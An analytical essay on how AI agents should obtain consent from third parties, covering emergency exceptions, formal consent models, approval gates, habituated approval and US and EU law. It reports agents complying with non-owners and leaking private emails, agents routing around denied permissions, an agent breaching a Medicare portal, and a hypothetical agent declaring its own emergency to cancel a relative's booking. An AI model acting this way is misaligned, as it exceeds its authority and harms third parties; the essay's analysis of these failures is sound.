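Some countries add protections similar to respecting known refusals in emergency care. Australia requires that researchers have no reason to think participants would have refused. The British draft excludes patients who strongly prefer one treatment and lets a doctor override the assigned treatment. Canada, Japan and Ethiopia expect researchers to involve or inform the community before at least some studies.

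Supporters of waivers argue that the usual rules contain a double standard. A doctor can give all her patients one of two common drugs out of habit and not tell them that she had a choice. If she chooses by coin toss to help find out which drug works better, she needs their consent. Iain Chalmers and William Silverman made this complaint in 1987. Their argument is persuasive when the doctor has no reason to prefer either drug. But patients assume that their doctor chose with them in mind, and they may care that she did not. Largent and colleagues report that most people would prefer that researchers ask for consent, although many accept a waiver once they understand that the study could not happen without one. Review boards also disagree about whether the same study qualifies for a waiver.

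Waivers require that asking for consent be impracticable, which would rule out most waivers for an AI agent, because it can write to 40 people in seconds. A waiver makes more sense where asking would defeat the purpose. If the reunion included a surprise party for a grandmother, asking her would spoil the surprise. The risk would be slight if she liked surprises, and she would find out at the party. But a user who wants to avoid a refusal can also claim that asking is impracticable. Researchers could do the same, which is why they do not grant their own waivers.

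### Approving the exception before the emergency

In the intubation trial, the review board decided beforehand that research without consent was justified for a class of patients, and the clinician at the bedside only checked whether a patient belonged to that class. Similarly, an agent could be permitted to contact the emergency services in circumstances that someone independent of its user had approved in advance.

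A trial in British Columbia and Columbus, Ohio, applied a similar arrangement to automated alerts. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* (Brooks, Tallon and colleagues, 2025) describes PulsePoint, an app that calls volunteers to help people with suspected cardiac arrest. When an emergency call-taker codes a call as a possible cardiac arrest in a public place, software can alert volunteers within about 400 metres without the call-taker's approval. For the trial, the software sent alerts for a random half of these calls, under a waiver of consent.

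The software acts by itself, but people decide what counts as an emergency. The researchers chose the codes, and a call-taker who has spoken to someone at the scene assigns them. The list in Columbus originally included "Unconscious Person", but the researchers removed it because it predicted cardiac arrest so poorly. They planned to measure the proportion of false alerts, and an independent board reviewed patients' safety every six months.

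An emergency rule for agents would need the same parts: a list of triggers, a limit on what the agent may do, and a person with the power to change both. It would also need to define when the permission ends. In medicine, it ends as soon as the patient or someone entitled to speak for her can answer. An agent has even less excuse for delay in seeking consent, since it can try to reach the affected person every minute.

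### The collapsed guest

Suppose the approved list covers someone who reports sudden symptoms and then stops answering. The agent has replied to the guest and heard nothing, so it phones her. It also asks the man whether she has ever refused this kind of help, but does not wait long for his reply. If nobody answers, it calls emergency services, says it is an AI agent, and passes on her message and address. The dispatcher decides whether to send an ambulance.

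The agent needs nothing else from her mailbox or the family's. It should not tell the other guests, or search for her medical history in case the paramedics want it. Once she can answer, the paramedics ask before treating her further, and the agent tells her what it shared and with whom. If she does not want her family to know which hospital she is in, the agent should not tell them.

Now suppose she was never in danger. She felt dizzy while mopping, sat down and dropped her phone in the bucket. Paramedics break her lock and find her making tea. The agent did not act wrongly just because she was well, just as a doctor does not act wrongly by treating a suspected heart attack that turns out to be indigestion. There was good reason to think she was in danger, and the agent had tried to ask her. But her lock is broken, and the ambulance was unavailable to anyone else during the visit. The man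 or the agent's provider should explain what happened and pay for the lock, and whoever maintains the list should hear about the mistake.

False alarms become a larger problem when agents read millions of messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that one message in 100,000 comes from someone who has collapsed, and that a trigger detects 90% of these but also goes off for one in 1,000 of the rest. In ten million messages, it would detect 90 real collapses and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so over 99% of its alarms would be false. If the agent phones each person before calling the emergency services, and 99% of those who are well pick up, only about 100 false alarms remain, and nearly half of its emergency calls would be genuine. Trying to ask the person is therefore a good way to find out whether there is an emergency.

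### When an agent declares its own emergencies

If an agent could decide for itself what counted as an emergency, it could avoid almost any other consent requirement. Suppose the hall will offer the new Saturday to the choir at noon unless someone gives up the old date. The aunt is on a flight, so the agent cancels her booking and records an emergency. Her case somewhat resembles an unconscious patient's, since the decision was urgent and she could not answer, but the delay threatened the man's plans and not her life. The agent had also known for days that it would need her permission. Under the US rule, researchers who could have identified a patient in advance cannot rely on the exception, and an agent that leaves its request until the last morning should not be able to either.

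This can happen even if the agent is honest, because its task gives it a reason to see a missed deadline as a serious harm. A fixed list makes such mistakes easier to find, because a reviewer can compare what the agent did with what the list allowed. If the agent defines emergencies as it goes along, its records will always contain one that fits what it did.

A fixed list will also leave out some emergencies. The list might mention only people who stop answering, and a guest might write that her kitchen smells of gas and she feels sleepy. A friend who read that message would call for help at once, and it would be absurd for an agent to do nothing because no reviewer had thought of gas. The slow growth of emergency research suggests that many people would go without help if reviewers had to approve each kind of danger before an agent could respond to it.

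The agent could have broader permission to warn the guest, its user or the emergency services about anything that looks life-threatening, because a warning leaves the next decision to a person. Someone should review warnings too, since they can be wrong or reveal something private. Unlocking the guest's door, opening her medical records or spending her money would remain forbidden unless the approved list allowed it.

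## Whether an agent can find the right people and obtain valid consent

The agent could call an ambulance for the collapsed guest without her consent, but it needs the aunt's consent before it cancels the hall. It can write to the aunt in seconds, but obtaining valid consent takes several steps, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them.

| Step | How it could fail with the aunt |
|---|---|
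| Foresee the effects | The agent does not realise that cancelling forfeits the deposit |
| Identify the people affected | The booking is in her name, but her husband paid half the deposit |
| Reach them | The contact list has her old address |
| Disclose enough | The message mentions the new date but not the deposit |
| Judge capacity and voluntariness | She agrees only because the agent says everyone else has |
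| Record the scope | The agent saves "aunt agrees" and later takes this as permission to book another hall in her name |
| Notice withdrawal | She changes her mind by phone, and nobody tells the agent |
| Pass limits on to other agents | She agrees if the hall refunds half the deposit, but the agent tells the hall's booking agent only to cancel |

Small failure rates add up across steps and people. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would complete all eight steps correctly for about 92% of people. If it had to ask all 40 guests, about three of the consents would be faulty.

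### How other people become involved

An agent cannot ask people for consent if it doesn't know it is affecting them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI assistants designed for one user that end up involving others. The researchers screened 3,470 records, kept 58 studies (53 of them from 2025 or 2026), and extracted 118 distinct risks. The studies supported 94 of these risks with their own evidence, such as experiments or interviews, and only argued for the other 24.

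The review identifies five ways in which other people become involved:

| Pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared use | Friends who split a subscription can read one another's conversations |
| Contact on the user's behalf | A workplace agent writes to colleagues for information |
| Shared infrastructure | Two people use an app separately, but it stores their data in one cache that does not distinguish between them |
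| Information about non-users | An agent combines emails, messages and calendar entries and infers something sensitive about a friend |
| Sensing | A wearable assistant picks up a conversation nearby |

Chen and colleagues recorded 123 instances of people being involved with an assistant. In 100 of them, the person used or shared the assistant or communicated with its user through it. The other 23 concerned people who were involved indirectly, such as a cousin whose illness is mentioned in a relative's mailbox. These people are the hardest to ask for consent, and researchers seem to have studied them least. The counts reflect what researchers chose to examine, so they do not show how common each problem is in practice.

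Because agents can infer facts that nobody stated, it is especially hard to foresee who will be affected. For example, an agent could work out that a friend is ill from several messages, none of which mentions the illness, so nobody could list the sensitive messages in advance.

Agents also have trouble consulting everyone they need to. In one study in the review, agents that gathered information from several people failed to contact everyone relevant, asked questions that were too specific, or stopped too early. Scheduling agents sometimes committed to a plan before confirming that everyone affected was available. These agents needed the answers to do their tasks well, whereas an agent that asks for consent has less reason to be thorough, because the answer may stop its task.

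The reply must also come from the right person. Chen and colleagues report that voice assistants have mistaken one person for another with a similar voice, and that personal agents have accepted superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was their owner. Any relative who can open the family's shared mailbox could send a "yes" from it.

Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the 118 risks and had only proposed responses to another 70. The review found no response to the remaining 16. The tested responses include separate memories for each person and filters that remove bystanders' voices. One mixed-reality system crops camera images to expose less of the surroundings, then asks the user, but not the other people in view, to confirm before sending the images to a model in the cloud. Most ways for bystanders to consent in real time or opt out were still proposals.

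### How agents treat people who are not their users

Third parties with no other protection have to rely on the agent's judgment. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only what looked overtly suspicious, such as a request to transfer their configuration files. One tester told an agent that time was running out and also asked for emails involving unrelated people. This was a case study, so it shows how agents can fail but not how often.

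Group conversations seem to make privacy leaks worse. In MuPPET, a test described by Chen and colleagues, models leaked more private information in conversations with several people than in comparable one-to-one conversations. In other tests in their review, assistants also made the opposite mistake and withheld information they could properly have shared.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) measures whether a personal agent serves its user when the interests of the platform it works through conflict with the user's. It uses invented users and platforms, and changes one pressure at a time to measure its effect. Across 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the pressures that mattered most were the platform's requests for data and the user's own consent rules. A simple rule-based agent did better than the models, and adding a checklist or a firewall closed at most a small part of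 the gap. The models that served their users most faithfully were also the least intrusive, so an agent can respect people's wishes without constantly asking about them.

The benchmark tests whether agents follow their own users' consent rules, which is presumably easier than respecting the unstated wishes of strangers. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' ethics, also treats asking for confirmation as part of preserving the user's control, and it covers other people through criteria on harm and deception. An agent could therefore meet the confirmation criterion by asking only the nephew whether to cancel his aunt's booking.

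### A formal model of consent

When Singh proposed building agents around consent in 2022, he found that they had no way to represent it or reason about it. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, offer one, which they presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In their model, an agent needs consent when an action requires or affects a resource that belongs to someone else. They represent each consent as

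⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩.

Consent is specific to the person giving it, whoever receives it, the terms they agree on, the receiver's stated goal and the action. If any of these changes, the old consent no longer applies.

For the hall, *G* is the aunt, *R* is the agent, *g* is moving the reunion and *t* is cancelling her booking. The terms normally include an authorisation and a commitment. Suppose the aunt will let the agent cancel once her nephew repays the deposit, but only until Friday. The condition on her authorisation is then

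deposit repaid ∧ ¬(Friday has passed),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In return, the agent commits to moving the reunion if it cancels the booking.

A consent can be in one of seven states:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | The agent has asked, and they are discussing terms |
| Deferred | They could not agree |
| Active | They have agreed |
| Unrealised | Friday has passed without a cancellation |
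| Renegotiate | The aunt or the agent has withdrawn from the agreement |
| Honoured | The agent has kept all the terms and moved the reunion |
| Violated | The agent has broken a term, for example by cancelling before the nephew repaid her |

Four algorithms apply the model. One looks up who owns the resource and checks whether that person has already consented. Another states a goal and negotiates terms. A third combines these two and lets the agent act only if it owns the resource or has consent. The last monitors active consents and updates their states.

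Anyone who owns a resource can be *G*, so the model can represent third parties such as the aunt, who is neither the agent's user nor the hall. It excludes the choir because the choir owns no part of the free Saturday. The model is therefore a version of the limited consent rule.

However, Apeiron and colleagues leave the hardest steps outside the model. The first algorithm calls a function that returns the resource's owner, but they do not explain how an agent would identify the owner. They also assume that the system learns of withdrawals, so it would miss one made over the phone. The model does not record whether the aunt had capacity or felt free to refuse. It can represent agents whose stated goal differs from their real one, which helps to describe deception but does not prevent it.

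A smaller flaw is that the monitoring rule treats a commitment as broken whenever the authorised action has happened but the goal has not been achieved. If the agent cancels the old hall and books the new one a minute later, the model marks the consent as violated after the cancellation and cannot change that once the new hall is booked. Adding a deadline to the commitment would fix this.

The assumption that each resource has only one owner is a bigger problem. Apeiron and colleagues illustrate the model with Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for faces in photos and allegedly stored biometric data without consent. In their version, the user who uploads a photo owns it and has authorised Facebook to scan it but not to store biometric data from it, so the model correctly identifies storage as a violation. But the photo may show friends who didn't upload it. A designer could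 list each face as a separate resource, but Facebook would then have to recognise each face before it could ask that person for consent to recognition.

*Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) leaves shared resources and consent from several people to future work, using a group photo as the example. The cousin's message, in a mailbox that several relatives share, raises the same difficulty. Apeiron and colleagues also had not yet tried the model in a real system or with users.

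### A protocol between agents and services

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) starts from the problem that when one agent uses another company's agent, logging in establishes that the first agent may use the service but not what it may do with the results. Kadaboina had previously built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them.

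Software can read every clause each time, so the protocol requires three kinds of record:

- a policy document, in which the service states its rules as separate machine-readable clauses;
- a consent record, in which the calling agent says for every clause whether it understands and disputes it;
- an adherence event, which records before each action which clause the agent considered, what it decided and why.

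If the agent disputes a clause, the service blocks only the functions that clause governs. Consent can lapse when the service's policy changes or when the agent's model, tools or instructions change.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent used a data-analysis agent whose policy prohibited behavioural profiling. The protocol blocked a request to analyse data for profiling but allowed one for statistical analysis. Kadaboina also tested nine properties of the protocol with a model checker, software that explores every possible sequence of events within set limits. One property was that an agent can never use a service without a consent record. All nine held for up to three policy updates and two changes to the agent.

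These checks do not verify that the agent's statements are true. An agent reports its own understanding, and Kadaboina acknowledges that a malicious agent could claim to understand a prohibition and then violate it. In the protocol's lighter mode, the agent makes its own decisions and the service records them, while the stricter mode makes the agent wait for the service's permission.

Anumati represents the user and the service, and covers third parties only if one of the service's clauses protects them. The hall could have a clause that allows only the person named on a booking to cancel it. The agent would then have to consider that clause before cancelling, which could protect the aunt well. But she has no part in writing the clause, and the protocol does not give her a copy of the record. The cousin is worse off, because the mailbox provider probably lets anyone with the password read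 everything.

A clause also helps only if agents obey it. Kadaboina cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which only six of 30 deployed agents came with an explicit statement that they respect robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay out. Another 16 had no clear statement about it.

The protocol's idea that consent can lapse when the model changes would be worth extending to third parties. A relative who let last year's agent read her messages may not want a newer model to read them if it can infer much more from them.

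### Gates before certain actions

A hard-coded gate is ordinary program code that stops an agent from taking certain actions, such as sending money, until somebody approves. It relies less on the agent's judgment because it is outside the language model, so a mistaken or manipulated model cannot simply skip it.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend checkpoints before an agent acts when the action is serious or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the user. A checkpoint after the agent has made a payment or sent a message is too late. Of the 63 documents they examined, 40 clearly described how software mediates an agent's use of tools, but only six clearly described where the checkpoints were. Developers may have checkpoints that they do not describe publicly.

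Most gates require the user's approval, so a gate on cancellations would require approval from the nephew, who wants to cancel. To give the aunt a say, the gate would have to require her approval, which the hall could arrange more easily than the agent. The hall's website could email a confirmation link to the person named on the booking, so the agent would not have to work out whose booking it was. Banks and airlines could do the same for accounts and tickets, but nobody keeps a similar record of whose secrets are in a mailbox.

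Gates can also fail to prevent harm from reading data. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an action that only reads data may need no interruption, while one that changes something may need confirmation first. That rule would protect the aunt's booking from changes, but an agent could still read the cousin's message without asking.

Agents may also get round a gate without intending to defeat it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents try another route when someone denies a permission request. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. If the hall's website blocked a cancellation, an agent might email the caretaker instead. The gate should therefore cover the loss of the booking by any route, but code that recognises an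 effect is much harder to write than code that recognises a particular command.

Limits are even harder to enforce when several agents are involved. Apeiron describes a hypothetical case in which a woman lets an agent send meeting invitations and pass that permission on to other agents. One of them invites a person she did not want there, and it is unclear whether she has given up the right to decide who is invited. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which an invalid approval passed through a chain of agents and still led to a booking. They found no method shown to prevent this reliably.

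### Consent to an agent whose actions nobody can predict

Suppose the agent reaches the aunt and she replies, "Fine, let it sort out the hall." She doesn't know what the agent will do, and perhaps nobody does. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that such uncertainty undermines consent to generative AI. They write mainly about the use of personal data to train models, so only part of their argument applies to agents.

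One obstacle to valid consent is its scope. A voice actor may agree to make recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could also be used to fake her endorsement of a politician. She cannot give informed consent to every possible use, because there is no end to them.

An agent has an advantage here because it can ask again once it has a specific plan, so the aunt need not approve every possible arrangement in advance. Unpredictability alone doesn't invalidate consent. The court in *Canterbury* considered it unrealistic to require doctors to disclose every risk, and patients consent to operations whose course no surgeon can predict exactly.

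The aunt could also consent within fixed limits. For example, she could let the agent spend up to £50 of her money and contact only the hall. She still could not predict what it would do, but she would know roughly how bad the result could be. A gate has to enforce these limits, because an unpredictable agent might break a promise to stay within them.

Such limits work less well for information. Pistilli and Trevelin cite Target, an American retailer that identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. An agent with permission to read a guest's harmless messages could make similar inferences, and a spending limit would not stop it. Open-ended consent for an agent to read is therefore harder to defend than consent for it to act within strict limits.

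Their second worry is that people cannot effectively withdraw consent. Removing someone's influence from a trained model may require retraining it. Researchers have made this easier by dividing the training data so that they can retrain only the parts of the model affected, but that does not recall the model's past outputs. Agents often keep what they learn in a separate memory, which should be easier to erase, but Chen and colleagues report that deleting information from memories shared by several users did not always remove it consistently.

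Recording a refusal creates another privacy problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that the logs needed to hold agents accountable can become a form of surveillance. If the log records that the cousin does not want software to read about her illness, anyone who opens it learns that she is ill. It would be better to record only which messages the agent must not open, and to restrict who can see the list.

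Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which consent given now reduces a person's freedom later. Someone who shares her financial history may enable an algorithm that later limits her access to credit. An agent could create a similar trap if it learned from a guest's replies which wording usually gets her to agree. Each consent would then make the next a little less voluntary. Pistilli and Trevelin have not shown that this happens, but it is a risk to test for.

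### Approval by habit

Asking each time avoids open-ended consent, but people who get many requests may stop reading them. Most of the evidence for this comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a prompt might ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script would do. These are reports of things that went wrong, so they do not show what share of all prompts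 people approve without thinking.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) measured changes in how often reviewers approved code written by agents. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, and changed by no more than two points for Codex and Cursor. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, the rate rose by an average of 8.7 to 9.8 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. The rate for Cursor fell by 10.3 points, but that figure comes from only ten reviewer-agent pairings.

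The similar increases suggest that reviewers became more lenient in general. But the agents may all have improved over the same period, which would also raise approval. Reviewing finished code differs from answering a permission prompt, so these results are only indirect evidence of how people respond to prompts.

Habitual approval matters more if an agent learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than what a person wants. An agent that stopped asking about actions its user had often approved could be treating approvals given out of fatigue as permission.

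Experienced users may partly make up for not reading every prompt by checking the agent's work as it goes along. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A third party cannot do this. The aunt never sees the agent working, so if she approves its message out of habit, she has no later chance to stop it.

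The agent can reduce this risk by asking less often and more clearly. Under the limited consent rule, it needs to ask only the aunt, the cousin and whoever speaks for the grandfather, while most of the 40 guests need only a notice of the new date. The message to the aunt should say that she will lose her booking and deposit, and that the hall may not give the date back. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is reversible and carry stronger warnings when it isn't.

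One considerate agent does not solve the problem if hundreds of others are also writing to her. She could have her own agent answer them, as the model by Apeiron and colleagues allows. Her agent would not get tired, but its approval would count as her consent only if she had authorised it to agree to that kind of request. The results of *SovereignPA-Bench* are a reason not to leave these decisions to a language model's judgment. She could instead give her agent a few fixed rules, such as to refuse anything that would cost her money and to forward her anything about her health. If a rule blocks too much, the nephew can still phone her.

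## Whether the law can enforce a consent rule for agents

If the aunt lives in the United States, the nephew may already need her consent before having his agent phone her. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calls to mobile phones in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The United States has therefore had a consent rule for machines for more than thirty years, and the record of that rule suggests how one for agents might fare.

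### Automated calls

The Act is a narrow version of the limited consent rule. It covers one kind of action, and the caller can usually tell whose permission he needs because he has her number. If he calls without her permission, she can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if he broke the law knowingly, and she doesn't have to prove a loss. The emergency exception should cover the agent's call to the guest who collapsed.

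The law requires much less for consent than medicine does. The FCC has long treated giving someone a phone number as permission for ordinary calls about the matter for which the number was given. The aunt gave her nephew her number, so he could argue that she has agreed, although she probably never expected to hear from software. The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that courts need not accept the FCC's interpretations, but a synthetic voice is artificial on any ordinary reading. If the agent writes to her instead, this rule does not apply. US law allows companies to send commercial email without prior consent, but they must stop when the recipient tells them to.

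Enforcement against illegal robocalls has been poor. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 53 billion automated calls in 2024. Many were lawful, such as pharmacy reminders, but many were not. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had fined robocallers $208.4 million since 2015 but had collected only $6,790. Enforcement is difficult because callers may use false numbers, work from abroad or have no money.

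The best-known case with an AI voice shows that rules are easier to enforce against phone companies than against individual callers. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, not for calling without consent. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. A phone company has a licence to protect and cannot easily disappear. Regulators of AI agents would probably also do better to focus on the few companies that supply the agents than on millions of users.

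### AI note-takers and the consent of everyone present

Recording laws come closer to the strict consent rule. US federal law allows a recording if one participant agrees, but California and about ten other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. In those states, one person can veto a recording that all the others want. In California, anyone recorded without consenting can claim $5,000 per violation.

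AI note-takers, which join online meetings to record and transcribe them, test these laws because the person who switches one on is often the only one with an account. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in a California federal court in August 2025, Justin Brewer alleged that Otter's software recorded him in a meeting although he had never signed up for Otter. He also alleged that Otter used such recordings to train its models and left its customers to get everyone else's permission. If he is right about the law, a host's agreement with the company does not determine the company's legal duties to the guests.

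Companies can reply that the software is only a tool the host uses, like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), about Google software that listened to customers' calls to businesses such as Verizon, a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. She reasoned that Google was more than a tool if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law. The test suits agents well, since an agent that keeps what it reads for other tasks is more than a tool under it.

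Recording laws are workable because the people who must agree are few and present, but those people often have little choice. Software can announce that it is recording and treat anyone who stays as having agreed. The only way to refuse is then to leave, which an employee may not feel free to do if their manager called the meeting. The laws also protect only those taking part, so if relatives discuss the cousin's illness on a recorded call, nobody needs her consent.

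### What European law gives people an agent affects

The EU's AI Act is better known than American phone law, but its main protection for third parties is weaker. That protection is the duty in Article 50 to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires anyone who uses AI to recognise emotions to inform the people exposed to it. Neither duty gives people a right to refuse. A guest who learns that software wrote her invitation can still ignore it, but telling the aunt that software cancelled her booking does not restore it.

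The Act does normally require companies to obtain informed consent from subjects when they test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. Subjects may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. But the Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, so the consent requirement leaves out bystanders, much as US research rules do. It also ends once the system goes on sale, when the system will affect far more people.

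Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts agents into nine categories by what they do. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants is high-risk, while a sales agent that writes to potential customers mainly has to meet Article 50 and data-protection law. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not mention agents by name, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on them. The paper concludes that a provider should first list everything its agent does to the outside world and everyone it affects. That is feasible for a recruitment agent, but the list for a general assistant could include almost anybody.

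Data-protection law reaches further. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may often process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The person can object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Health data have stronger protection, because a company may not process them unless an exception applies, most obviously explicit consent. This protection is close to what the limited consent rule would give the cousin.

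She may struggle to find someone to enforce the consent rule against. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, which may cover a man planning a family party. It still applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for those activities, so the agent's provider may have duties to her, but it is unclear how far those duties extend when the provider only follows a user's instructions. To enforce the rule, she also has to know that the agent read the message.

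| Rule | Does she have to be told? | May she refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on artificial voices | Yes, since the caller needs her consent | Yes, before the call |
| California's recording law | Yes | Yes, though often only by leaving |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless it is obvious | No |
| AI Act, tests in real conditions | Yes, if she is a subject | Yes, if she is a subject |
| GDPR, ordinary data | Usually | She may object, but the company may have reasons to continue |
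| GDPR, health data | Usually | Yes, unless an exception other than consent applies |

### When the user agrees and the platform does not

In the most prominent lawsuit about agents and permission, the third party is Amazon, which has ample legal resources. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had said before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

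Amazon won at first. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On this view, a user's permission could not replace the platform's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there.

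The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out in detail:

1. The user's own browser fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
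3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser carries them out.

The federal anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. On this reading, the user is the one who accesses Amazon, because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges also feared that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. Civil-liberties groups had urged them to reject that reading, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

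The court did not rule that the user's consent is enough. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be powerful. Ropes & Gray describe an earlier dispute in which the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the anti-hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

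Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and soon afterwards, on September 21, filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon thus relied on its customers' agreement to its terms to override the consent they had given the agent.

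Muse may also be in a weaker legal position than Comet. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on Meta's own cloud computers. Ropes & Gray point out that the August ruling might not protect an agent whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The two products do much the same thing for customers, so it would be odd if Amazon's right to refuse depended on which computer sent the request.

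There are good arguments for and against legally enforcing such refusals. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks why the law should not back a preference that Amazon has made so clear. But he also warns that if websites set up more such barriers, ordinary people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without checking whether they may. Amazon's reasons are also mixed. It says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, but Amazon also earned $68 billion from advertising last year, and an agent that shops for people does not look at advertisements. If the law enforced every owner's refusal, a dominant shop could decide which assistants its customers may use.

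The aunt has a simpler reason than Amazon to refuse, but far less power to do so. Amazon can write terms, block traffic and sue, while she can only sue, after she has lost the booking. The August ruling would at least make it hard for her nephew to blame the software, because if the agent is a tool, he is the one who used it.

### Finding out and objecting

Shi and DiFranzo looked for procedures that would help someone in her position, but only one of their 63 documents clearly showed a way to challenge an action. That document described how to design contestable AI in general rather than a particular agent. Another 28 mentioned something relevant without explaining how it would work. A feedback form counted as a clear case only if a person could use it to obtain a review or remedy.

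Deployed agents may still have such procedures. The sample mostly left out contracts and support pages, where complaints processes often appear, and researchers have little reason to describe them in papers. The audit does suggest that developers think much more about what agents can do than about who may object. In a keyword search of the same material, terms for tools and activity records had a mean hit rate of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for terms such as "appeal" and "rollback".

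Shi and DiFranzo propose that the person affected by each serious action receive an identifying number for it, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to seek correction. The affected person should be able to complain without an account or access to the agent's full records. They have not tested this, but something like it seems necessary, because a cancelled booking looks the same whether a person or a program cancelled it.

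When the affected person finds out matters just as much. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months the government could not investigate, demand that anyone delete what the agent had obtained, or warn people if their records were at risk.

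If the effects had been serious, late notice would have made most remedies useless. A court can order a company not to disclose a medical record, but the order won't help once others have copied it. A patient can watch for fraud only if she knows somebody has her details. Records of what an agent did may also disappear before anyone asks for them.

Existing notification laws do not fully solve this. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, starting when the organisation becomes aware of it. If an agent enters a system unnoticed, the agent's developer may be the first to find out. The developer should then have its own deadline for telling the system's owner, and the owner should tell the people affected. These duties would not give anyone a veto, but they would help people learn when a veto had been ignored, and a veto is of little use without that knowledge.

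### What developers tell their models about other people

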